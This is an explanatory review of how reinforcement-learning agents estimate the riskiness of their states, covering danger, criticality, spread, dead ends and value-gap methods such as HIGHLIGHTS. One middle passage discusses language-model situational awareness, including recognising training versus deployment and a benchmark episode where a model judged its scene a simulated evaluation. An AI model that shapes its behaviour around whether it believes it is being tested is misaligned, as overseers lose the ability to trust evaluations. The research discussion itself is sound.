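# Situational awareness in reinforcement-learning agents: does an agent know how risky its current state is?

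## What does situational awareness mean for a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, controllers for robots and cars, and language models. Situational awareness is an older idea from the study of pilots and other operators of complex machines. It roughly means understanding what is happening and what is likely to happen next. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the question is whether it carries any information about how risky its current state is, and whether that information affects what it does.

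Suppose such an agent is driving a car. On an empty, dry motorway, it can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift within its lane without affecting how the journey ends. Then the car comes up behind another vehicle, which brakes hard. For the next second or two, a wrong choice means a collision. The agent and its controls haven't changed, but the car has moved from a state in which almost any action is safe to one in which very few are.

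### The basic vocabulary

A state is the situation at one moment. For the car, the state is its speed, its lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as braking or holding its speed. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number the designers chose to express success or failure. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. It often assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.95 for braking and 0.05 for holding speed in a given state.

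An agent that looked only to the next reward would drive badly, so the quantity that counts is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (below 1) for each step of delay. The state value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Salfinger (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Cognitive Situation Management*, gives the standard formula, which written out reads

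V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | the agent starts in s],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards and E stands for the average over everything that chance and the policy may bring. The action value Q(s,a) is the same average with the first action fixed: the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

An invented example shows how the two differ. A car receives a reward of 1 for every second of safe driving, with γ = 0.99, so an endless safe drive has a return of 100. A collision gives a reward of −100 and ends the drive. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the probability of a collision is 0.02 if the car brakes and 0.90 if it holds its speed. Q is then 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 96 for braking and 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 100 = −80 for holding speed. If the policy brakes with probability 0.95, the state's value V is about 87. On an empty road, V and both action values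 are close to 100. The emergency therefore lowers V by about 13 but widens the gap between the action values from almost 0 to 176.

"Risk" can therefore mean danger (how likely the agent is to fail if it follows its own policy), criticality (how much the return depends on the action taken), or spread (how widely the possible returns vary, especially towards the bad end).

Many agents contain a critic, often a neural network, that learns from experience to estimate V or Q, because the agent isn't given the true values. These estimates may be wrong. Both the true values and the estimates depend on the agent's policy as well as its environment, so the risk of a state depends partly on how the agent acts. For example, a gap of thirty metres may be safe for a policy that brakes early but dangerous for one that brakes late.

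### Three uses of one term

The oldest use comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) collects papers from a conference on the subject, including one in which Mica Endsley restates her influential three-level definition. The operator perceives elements of the surroundings, comprehends what they mean for his or her goals, and projects their state into the near future. A driver in the motorway case sees the brake lights and the shrinking gap, understands that the gap is closing faster than the car can slow down, and foresees a collision.

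Endsley treats this awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the decision that follows it and from the outcome. In a study of human error in aircraft accidents, she found that 26.6 per cent involved poor decisions by crews who appeared to have adequate awareness. Poor awareness, in turn, does not always lead to harm. A disoriented pilot at high altitude often comes to none, because there is time and room to recover. Behaviour and performance are therefore only indirect signs of awareness, so Endsley proposed to measure it directly. Her Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions about all three levels. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record and marks each one right or wrong within a tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for ground speed. The questions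 cover everything the operator ought to know, so that nobody can prepare by watching one dial.

Critics worried that the freezes would disturb what they were meant to measure. Endsley tested this with six former military pilots who flew 90 simulated air-combat missions. In a third of the missions the pilots knew that no freeze would come, in a third they expected one that never came, and in a third they expected one and got it. Neither kills nor losses differed significantly between the conditions, though with only six pilots the test cannot rule out a modest effect. Still, the principle is sound, and its use has spread beyond aviation. In the same volume, Collier and Follesø describe a version for nuclear control rooms that asks about 35 plant measurements in the past, the present and the near future. In a trial with six people of varying expertise, scores for the three time frames did not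 correlate significantly with one another. This trial was also small, but it gives some reason to test foresight separately instead of inferring it from a good grasp of the present.

Projection is the part of Endsley's account most relevant to risk, because danger depends on what happens next. Her method also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A researcher can stop a simulated agent in any state, run it forward from there a thousand times, and count the failures. But a game-playing agent cannot fill in a questionnaire, so the researcher has to use something else in place of its answers, such as the critic's estimate or the network's activations.

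Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016), in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, brought the term into reinforcement learning with a different meaning. They use "situational awareness" interchangeably with "risk sensitivity" and "risk attitude". In their main example, a football team that is one goal down with ten minutes left should attempt long passes and distant shots, while a team that is one goal up should keep the ball and waste time. Both teams want to win, but how much risk each should accept depends on the score and the time left. Mankowitz and colleagues call this time-based awareness, and they add a spatial kind, in which a car's attitude to risk depends on whether the lane is narrow or wide and the road wet or dry. Their agent maximises the probability that its total reward reaches a set threshold, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the expected return.

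Part of this concerns knowing one's risk. The footballing agent has to register the score and the time remaining because they change its chance of failing, but its willingness to gamble is a separate matter. One driver may correctly estimate the chance of a collision at 5 per cent and overtake anyway, while another wrongly estimates it at 0.1 per cent and stays back out of general caution. Mankowitz and colleagues cite Endsley for the term, but Endsley lists riskiness among the personality traits that can lead to a bad decision even when awareness is good. Their usage is closer to their other reference, Smith and Hancock's *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness* (1995), which rejects the choice between awareness as knowledge and awareness as process and ties it to goals in the task environment. For agents, it is better to keep risk attitude separate from risk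 estimation, because a designer can change either one without changing the other.

Researchers who work on language models use the term in another sense. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build models like it, can recognise whether it is currently in training, testing or deployment, and knows that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He will not look for the medicine until he realises that he may be Brad Pitt. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) emphasise how a policy uses its knowledge. A situationally aware policy, in their definition, identifies which of its knowledge is relevant to itself and its context,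 and applies that knowledge when it chooses actions.

Researchers again usually test for this by asking the model a question. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), they show a model data or runtime logs typical of pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment and ask which stage it is most likely in. Researchers disagree about whether today's models pass such tests for the right reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence as conflicted, because a model that recognises a published benchmark may have memorised it. Much of the disagreement comes from how situational awareness is defined. The safety report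 counts observable outputs and their effects, whereas the reviewers look for signs that the model has access to its own states.

Knowing whether it is in training or deployment tells an agent little about the risk of its next action. A model may know that it is deployed but not that the command it is about to run will delete a customer's records. Conversely, a driving agent can track the danger of every gap in traffic without knowing that it is a program in training. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, includes an episode where both kinds of knowledge appear. The model's written reasoning identified the scene as a simulated evaluation and noted that refusing might be the correct behaviour, but the model then poured the liquid as the operator had asked.

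Self-knowledge does carry over from the language-model sense of situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels of situational awareness, from a system's recognition that it is an AI up to self-modelling, where it predicts its own behaviour and the limits of its reasoning. Danger depends on the agent's own policy, so an agent that could predict its own mistakes would have part of what it needs to estimate its danger. Ngo and colleagues similarly observe that a policy choosing between courses of action would benefit from understanding its own capabilities. But self-knowledge is not always necessary. *AI Awareness* (2025) classes collision avoidance as knowledge of the environment that implies no self-reflection, and a critic can learn that short gaps lead to bad outcomes without a separate model of the agent whose driving causes them.

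### Awareness without consciousness

Situational awareness does not require an agent to feel anything. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as a system's ability to take in information, keep it, and use it in pursuit of a goal, and describes Endsley's concept as entirely functional. The paper compares its definition with the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feeling of being in a state, and access consciousness, the availability of a state's content for reasoning and action. Functional awareness resembles access consciousness, except that access consciousness implies a subject to whom the information is available. The paper leaves that difference unsettled and avoids the word "consciousness" because it would draw artificial systems into disputes about consciousness and animal minds. Calling a driving agent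 aware of danger in the functional sense means that it carries information about danger and uses it, whether or not it has any subjective experience.

Meertens and colleagues also distinguish awareness as a lasting capacity from awareness as a temporary state. Both matter for risk. One well-timed stop when the vehicle ahead brakes may show that a self-driving car registered the danger at that moment, but it is weak evidence that the car can register danger across different traffic, weather and roads.

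### Computable, represented, used

People who say that an agent "knows" its risk may mean that an observer can compute the risk from the agent's outputs, that the agent represents the risk internally, or that it uses the risk to choose actions. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A robot might be trained to cross a raised platform with a white line along every edge, where a fall ends the episode with a heavy penalty. It learns to always turn away from white lines, and it never falls. Its action probabilities are spread evenly in the middle of the platform and concentrated on a single action near the edge, so an observer can use them to compute a score that rises wherever a wrong step would be fatal. The score is useful, but the robot only detects white lines. If someone paints a line across the middle of the platform, the robot turns away from it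 and the score rises, even though the floor there is solid. If oil is spilled a metre from the edge, the robot is more likely to slide off, but nothing inside it changes.

To represent risk, an agent must have some internal quantity that tracks risk even when the familiar cue no longer does. The line detector carried information about risk in the original scene because lines and drops occurred together, but that alone is not enough. An observer may also calculate something that the agent never does. Subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest gives the observer a measure of the stakes, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value doesn't use that difference to choose. It behaves the same whether the other actions are slightly worse or disastrous.

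Suppose the robot has also trained on oily floors, and a layer deep in its network responds to the robot's chance of falling, whatever the cause. If the later layers do not use that response, the robot represents its risk but does not act on it, and an observer who sees only the outputs cannot recover that risk from them. A milder version of this occurs in practice with critics. Many training methods use the critic only to improve the policy, which acts alone after training. The critic's estimate may still drop sharply on the oil, but the robot would take the same path if the critic were disconnected.

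An agent can use an estimate of risk only if it represents that estimate. But an experimenter sees only behaviour that suits the risk, and the robot with its white lines shows that such behaviour can come from habit. Endsley describes the human counterpart, in which practised operators match patterns to actions automatically and perform well with little attention, but respond less to anything new. Even when an agent does use an estimate of risk, an observer can't necessarily compute the risk from outside. A robot that weighs its chance of falling but outputs only a movement command turns left at the edge, just as a robot acting from habit does, and the observer can't recover an estimate of danger from one left turn.

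Salfinger explains why the ambiguity is hard to avoid in modern agents. A deep network learns to assess the situation and to decide what to do in the same training process, and often only its actions can be observed, so it remains unclear what representation of the situation it has learned. Examining the network's internals can provide some evidence. Ngo and colleagues cite a network trained to play capture-the-flag in which particular neurons respond when opponents take the agent's flag. This suggests that the network represents the event, but their definition of planning towards goals also requires that the policy consistently use its representations to choose actions.

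John Flach, in the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, warns against circular reasoning in which a researcher sees a pilot fail to respond to a threat, calls this a loss of situation awareness, and then gives that loss as the cause of the failure. Saying that an agent crashed because it was unaware of the danger is circular in the same way if the crash is the only evidence. The remedy is to measure the supposed awareness independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, and then to intervene. With the robot, a researcher can spill the oil and check whether the internal quantity rises even though no white line is near. The researcher can then raise the quantity artificially, without changing the platform, and see whether the robot changes its route.

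## What makes a state risky?

Researchers have written formulas for danger, criticality and spread, and these formulas often give conflicting assessments of the same state. Four invented states illustrate the conflicts. In each one, the agent chooses between two actions, and the episode then ends in success, with a return of 10, or failure, with a return of −10.

- Field: the better action always succeeds and the other fails one time in twenty, so Q = (10, 9).
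- Bridge: one action carries the agent across and the other takes it over the edge, so Q = (10, −10).
- Ice: whichever action the agent takes, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. Each action is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so Q = (8, 8).
- Slope: the agent is already sliding and both actions fail, so Q = (−10, −10).

The table assumes that the agent always takes the best action, or either one where they tie.

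| State | V | Highest minus lowest Q | Highest minus mean Q | Failure probability | Mean of the worst 10% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Bridge | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ice | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −10 |
| Slope | −10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |

No single column separates all four states. A low V is the simplest warning sign, but it only clearly identifies the slope. V is 10 on the bridge, the same as in the field, although a single mistake on the bridge is fatal. On the ice V is 8, only slightly lower than in the field, yet a tenth of the journeys across it end in disaster. Both versions of the action gap are large on the bridge but zero on the ice and the slope, where the agent's choice makes no difference.

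V can also fall for harmless reasons. A car that earns a reward of 1 for every second of safe driving has a V of about 5 when five seconds of its trip remain, even if the road is empty.

### Danger

The most direct measure of danger is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start by marking a set of error states, Φ, such as a collision or an explosion. Entering one ends the episode, which is a single run of the task. Other final states end the episode without harm. The risk of a state s under a policy π is then

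ρ^π(s) = P(the agent ends in a state in Φ | it starts in s and follows π).

This probability is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. In every other state, it depends on the policy. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses the same definition and adds that an error state involves damage or injury to the agent or to something else.

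Geibel and Wysotzki also prove that ρ is itself a value function. They assign a penalty of 1 for entering an error state and 0 for everything else. The total penalty for an episode is then either 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of failure. The proof requires that later penalties are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain crash a hundred steps away would count as 0.37 instead of 1.

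Geibel and Wysotzki object that giving the agent a large negative reward for entering an error state, and then monitoring V, would not tell the designer how likely an error is. In the four example states, the probability can be calculated from V as (10 − V)/20, but only because every success has the same return. In a chemical plant, their example, the return is the plant's yield, so a lower V might mean a greater chance of an explosion or just a smaller output. They also think it inappropriate to combine the harm from an explosion with the yield in a single number when human lives are affected.

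The probability of ever failing ignores when the failure comes and how bad it is. *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations* (Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) addresses both with two indicators. The hazard indicator is the probability of reaching any failure state within a fixed number of steps. The risk indicator multiplies the probability of each failure by its cost and adds the results. A robot with a 0.2 chance of a scratch (cost 1) and a 0.01 chance of injuring someone (cost 100) has a hazard of 0.21 and a risk of 1.2, most of which comes from the possible injury.

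Fiorino and colleagues tested the indicators in a grid of 60 squares with a limit of three steps, and found that much larger limits made the indicators less useful. In their simplest grid, for example, the robot moves at random and the only exit is a failure square. The robot will eventually reach that square from anywhere, so without a step limit every square would have the same hazard, 1.

García and Fernández then propose a quite different risk function. Their agent remembers the states it met while following a safe demonstrator. A new state has a risk of 0 if it is close enough to a remembered one, and 1 otherwise. This function helps an agent explore without crashing a helicopter, but it measures unfamiliarity, so even a harmless field would have a risk of 1 if the agent had never seen it.

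### Criticality

Criticality compares the actions available in a state. The two gaps in the table are

highest minus lowest: max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

highest minus mean: max Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a),

where |A| is the number of actions and the sum runs over all of them. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, define criticality more loosely, as the variability of the expected return across the available actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest the variance of the action values, suitably rescaled, as an estimate. The unscaled variance is 0.25 in the field, 100 on the bridge, and 0 on the ice and the slope.

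With two actions, all three measures rank states in the same order, but with more actions the rankings can differ. Suppose a driving agent has ten actions. On an open road, nine of them are worth 10 and one, steering into the wall, is worth −10. On a narrow ledge, one action is worth 10 and the other nine are worth −10. The highest value minus the lowest is 20 in both places, and the variance is 36 in both, because neither measure depends on whether the rare action is the good one or the bad one. The highest value minus the mean is 2 on the road and 18 on the ledge, which fits most people's idea of where a driver has to be careful.

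Each gap measures a different loss. The highest value minus the lowest is the loss from taking the worst action once and then returning to the policy. The highest minus the mean is the average loss from taking one random action, which true criticality extends to several random actions in a row. The first gap is more informative if an adversary may take over the controls, and the second if the agent is merely prone to slips.

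Neither gap suits a robot arm whose errors are small. The arm can choose from a continuous range of movements, and it will rarely fling its gripper across the room, but it may well miss by a few millimetres. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore define criticality as the worst loss that a small error can cause. With higher values meaning better outcomes, their measure is

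C(s) = Q(s,a) − min Q(s, a + δ),

where a is the action that a human demonstrator took and the minimum runs over every disturbance δ within a set limit. To estimate it, they freeze the robot's policy and train an adversary that adds small disturbances to its actions and tries to make it fail. A critic learns alongside the adversary. Its values therefore assume that the disturbances continue after the current step, whereas the ordinary gaps assume a single lapse.

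Ciftci and colleagues compared the measures on a recorded demonstration in which a robot picks up a hammer. Their own score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up over the handle. The robot hasn't touched anything yet, but this state is already critical because a slightly crooked approach will make the hammer slip. The highest Q-value minus the mean and the variance of Q both miss this phase and peak later, when the robot is in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues argue that a large difference between arbitrary actions doesn't mean small errors are dangerous, and that averaging over all actions requires a critic that is accurate even for movements the robot never makes. The comparison covers only one demonstration, and the researchers judged the curves by what looks critical to a person.

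### Spread

The ice and the slope both have a gap of zero, but the slope has only one possible outcome and the ice has two. To measure how bad the bad outcomes are, researchers often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst share α of outcomes. *Return Capping* (2025) defines it in two steps. The value at risk is the return found at the α mark when all outcomes are lined up from worst to best:

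VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α,

where Z is the return. CVaR averages this quantity over every mark from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(Z) dx.

If returns vary continuously, CVaR equals the average of all returns at or below VaR_α. With only a few possible returns, that average can be far from CVaR. The worst 20 per cent of outcomes on the ice are half failures and half successes, so CVaR is 0. But VaR at the 20 per cent mark is 10, and the average of all returns at or below 10 is 8, the ordinary mean. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives "average value-at-risk" and "expected shortfall" as other names for CVaR.

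CVaR depends heavily on α. When α is 1, CVaR equals V. At 0.5, it is 6 on the ice and −10 on the slope. At 0.1, it is −10 on both, so the table's last column doesn't distinguish the ice, where the journey will probably succeed, from the slope, where it certainly won't.

As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return, and some methods optimise only for that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but may get only 44 + 2γ, while another always gets 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the expected return chooses the first policy to gain one extra unit on average. An agent that maximises the worst return chooses the second, which seems sensible here. But it would make the same choice however unlikely the bad outcome was, and the survey cites a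 test in a cliff environment where this approach was extremely pessimistic.

A state's threat is a related measure of how far the return could fall below its expected value, V(s). It is CVaR, or another measure of downside risk, applied to the return minus V(s). On the ice, the worst tenth of outcomes average −10 and V is 8, so they average 18 below the expected return. On the slope, the agent is certain to fail and V is already −10, so the threat is zero.

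For this reason, spread is a poor measure of danger. Geibel and Wysotzki found this with variance, a common measure of risk in earlier work. In their grid world, the return of a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than that of a policy that heads for the goal as fast as possible. All policies in that world also have the same worst case. The four example states show a similar pattern, with a return variance of 36 on the ice and 0 on the slope.

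Variance does help to explain how spread and criticality are related. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, use a standard identity that splits the variance of a reward into two parts. Applied to returns, it reads

Var(return) = Var over actions of Q(s,a) + average over actions of Var(return | a).

The first term comes from the choice of action and the second from everything after it. If the agent picks each action with equal probability, the total variance on the bridge is 100, all of it from the choice. On the ice it is 36, all of it from chance. In the field it is 9.75, of which only 0.25 comes from the choice. Two states can therefore produce a similar mix of successes and failures even though better decisions would help in only one of them.

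Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, make much the same distinction in words. They reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk, so they proposed their own. Domain risk is the possibility that an action turns out worse than it could have, as on the ice. Policy risk arises when the agent takes one action although another could have led to something better, as when it steps off the bridge. Exploration risk covers bad outcomes of actions that the agent has hardly tried, and it disappears as the agent learns. Once the agent knows the slope, the slope fits none of these definitions, because failure there is certain and neither a different action nor better luck could have prevented it.

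### Dead ends

States like the slope are called dead ends. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next. They studied patients with sepsis in intensive care, where a dead end means that the patient will die regardless of further treatment. The opposite is a rescue state, from which some sequence of treatments is certain to reach a good outcome. Recovery is not guaranteed in practice, because the doctors still have to find the right treatment at every step.

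Fatemi and colleagues identify dead ends using a separate decision problem, in which the only reward is −1 for entering a bad final state (here, the patient's death) and nothing is discounted. Q*_D and V*_D are the values in this problem if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Since the return is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, −V*_D(s) is the lowest probability of death that any policy could achieve from s. It equals 1 exactly when s is a dead end.

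The lowest achievable danger is close to Geibel and Wysotzki's ρ, but ρ measures danger under the agent's actual policy. An agent that tosses a coin to pick its action on the bridge has a danger of 0.5, while the lowest achievable danger there is 0. On the ice both figures are 0.1, and on the slope both are 1. The difference between the two figures is the part of the danger that a better policy could remove.

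Fatemi and colleagues also derive a rule for avoiding bad treatments:

π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q*_D(s,a).

The rule limits the probability of choosing treatment a to the best remaining chance of a good outcome after it. If a treatment leads to death with a probability of 0.8 even with perfect care afterwards, doctors should choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. The rule only makes sense while there are good alternatives. In a dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, which no policy can satisfy because the probabilities of its actions must add up to 1.

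Dead ends can last a long time. In a toy grid from Fatemi and colleagues, an agent in the dead-end region may wander for many steps before it reaches a "death gate". Its danger is 1 and its criticality is 0 throughout. They point out that the states just outside the region are possibly the most important to flag, since they may offer the last chance to intervene. An alarm based only on the action gap would sound at the edge and stop once the agent had crossed it, and an operator could easily take the silence to mean that the danger had passed.

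V is also an unreliable guide near dead ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) studies planning problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost, and considers what happens if the designer sets a fixed penalty for entering a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the agent's next step costs 10, leading to a dead end with probability 0.95 and to the goal otherwise. The expected cost is 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105, so this state looks worse than the dead end, although the agent could still reach the goal. A larger penalty would fix this case, but in another of the paper's examples the state's cost exceeds the penalty by the same small amount however large the penalty is.

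### How risk depends on the policy

All of these measures except Fatemi and colleagues' V*_D and Q*_D assume a particular policy. Danger, for instance, changes if the agent in the four example states starts acting at random on one step in ten. It then takes the worse of its two actions with a probability of 0.05, so its danger rises from 0 to 0.05 on the bridge and from 0 to 0.0025 in the field, but stays the same on the ice and the slope. The increase is proportional to the action gap, so criticality can be seen as adding a measure of how quickly danger grows when the agent becomes less reliable.

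Criticality also depends on the policy, because the action values do. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a basketball player who could attempt a three-point shot. The moment isn't very critical for a novice, who will probably miss, but it is for a professional. Suppose that not shooting is worth nothing, and that the novice scores 5 per cent of such shots and the professional 40 per cent. Shooting is then worth an average of 0.15 points to the novice and 1.2 points to the professional, so the professional has eight times as much to lose by hesitating.

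Skill can also make a state less critical. A driver who knows how to recover from a skid loses little by entering a bend slightly too fast, while the same mistake may put a beginner in a ditch. Better agents do not consistently face more critical states or fewer, and a map of critical states made for one agent may be wrong for another.

Spielberg and Azaria also consider weighting each action in the variance by the probability that the agent will take it. For example, a driver on a straight, empty road could hit a wall by turning the wheel sharply, so the state might score as critical without the weighting. Hardly anybody drives like that, so weighting by the policy brings the score closer to what people regard as critical.

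On the bridge, however, weighting lowers the variance even though a slip would still be fatal. The ordinary variance there is 100. The weighted variance is 19 for an agent that takes the safe action 95 per cent of the time, and 0 for one that always takes it. A weighted score is reasonable for predicting how this agent's results will vary if nothing interferes with it. The unweighted values are more useful for predicting what would happen after a sensor fault or a gust of wind.

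Criticality changes during training because the policy changes. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues tracked the variance of Q during training in a maze where the agent has to pass through a narrow gap between two cliffs. In one of their agents, the estimated criticality of the gap rose and later faded, although agents trained in the same way maintained their performance. The gap was 0.3 units high and each step was 0.5 units long, so a step up or down would still have ended in a cliff. The stakes were therefore unchanged, and only the critic's estimate had changed. In other cases, a falling score can mean that the agent has become better at recovering from mistakes.

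### Critical for training

Chen and colleagues (2026) use "critical state" for a different property. They study language models that call software tools over several turns of a conversation, and they call a point in the conversation critical if training the model's response at that point is likely to improve it. They set three conditions: the training reward has to capture how the response affects success at the task, the model has to have room for improvement, and different responses have to lead to different average rewards.

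They tested this on tasks where a tool that the model needs is missing at first and becomes available one turn later. Training could target the response before the tool appeared or the one after. They estimated that the choice of response accounted for more of the variance in reward after the tool appeared (0.0267) than before it did (0.0103). Training a Gemma model on the later response raised its accuracy from 14 to 28.3 per cent, while training it on the earlier one lowered its accuracy to 9.5 per cent. But training a different model, Nemotron, on the earlier response produced a gain of 4.4 percentage points. Which point is critical in this sense therefore depends on what the model has yet to learn.

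A state can be critical in the sense that a wrong action there would cause failure, but not in the sense that more training there would help. Ciftci and colleagues retrained robot policies with extra weight on the states that their measure scored as critical, and the average success rate over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5 to 61.5 per cent. But on one task, inserting a peg into a hole, it fell from 26 to 25 per cent. They attribute this to the original policy already being accurate in the critical states, which left little to gain from practising them. Similarly, an agent that always crosses the bridge safely would learn nothing from more training there, even though a wrong step would still make it fall.

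## How do value estimates show which states an agent treats as critical?

Anyone with access to a critic's estimates can compute the action gap in every state the agent visits. Even if the estimates are wrong, the gaps show which states the agent has learned to treat as critical.

### Spending advice where it matters

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the gap between a teacher's highest and lowest Q-values in a state to decide when it should advise a student. The teacher has already mastered a task that the student is just starting. It watches the student practise and may tell it which action to take, but only a fixed number of times. In the simplest scheme, early advising, the teacher gives all its advice at the start, when the student knows least. In importance advising, it gives advice only in states where the gap is at least a threshold t.

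Torrey and Taylor credit this measure to Clouse, who used it in 1996 to estimate how confident a learner was in a state. They compute it from the teacher's fully trained Q-values instead of the student's. Early in training, the student's Q-values may be close together only because it hasn't yet learned how much a mistake reduces its return.

They tested the schemes on Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts, and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher could give advice 1,000 times in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 times in Mountain Car. The gap varied in both tasks, even though no single move in Mountain Car can win or lose the episode.

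Torrey and Taylor measured how fast the students learned in ten pairings of teacher and student. Importance advising and early advising differed significantly in four of the six Pac-Man pairings and in all four Mountain Car pairings. Importance advising generally had a small advantage. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one, which favours importance advising a little because early advising has no threshold to tune.

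In a third scheme, the student announces its next action, and the teacher corrects it only if the state is important and the action is wrong. This scheme consistently beat importance advising in Pac-Man. The value gap shows where a mistake would be serious, but the student may already know what to do there.

### Choosing what to show people

People have limited time to learn about an agent, and a prospective passenger would learn very little from an hour of footage of a self-driving car in a traffic jam. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) therefore chooses short clips using the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in each state. Its algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games, computes the gap at every step, and keeps the five states with the largest gaps so far. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states around the chosen one, and a minimum interval between clips prevents them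 from overlapping.

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty participants saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent should play for them, and they were paid a small bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading because the best agent seemed to take foolish risks in them. The advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the advantage over random clips was significant for all three pairs of agents, and the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high.

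A summary chosen only by the size of the gap may contain five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. The second experiment therefore tested a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps whichever has the larger gap. This leaves room for less critical states of other kinds. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the original algorithm. Many participants explained their choice by noting that the weaker agent's summary showed a ghost catching it.

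Participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved their choices over random clips in only one comparison, and they were no more confident with it there. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a short summary has left out. These omissions depend on the agent's own Q-values, so a poor agent may fail to identify the states that would expose its weaknesses. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

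The lowest Q-value is also unreliable when an agent has many actions. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to an Atari version of Pac-Man with nine joystick actions instead of four. They found that the highest Q-value minus the lowest no longer worked well as a measure of a state's importance. Some actions overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often produce the same move, and two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, so the estimate may be arbitrarily low. They replaced the lowest Q-value with the second-highest.

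A study with 133 participants then tested the summaries. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the better agent in an average of 2.1 out of three comparisons, compared with 1.63 for people who saw clips of the situations the agent met most often (p = 0.014). Two other groups also saw heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's decisions. The difference in correct choices between those two groups was not significant.

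The new measure, the highest Q-value minus the second-highest, can also miss a critical state when two actions are equally good. Suppose "left" and "up-left" both take Pac-Man away from a ghost and have Q-values of 10, while the other seven actions lead into it and have Q-values of −10. The new measure is 0 although most moves are fatal, whereas the highest Q-value minus the mean is 15.6.

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, argue that the gap alone is not enough and multiply it by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal:

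I(s) = (max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)) × |V(s) / V(s_final)|,

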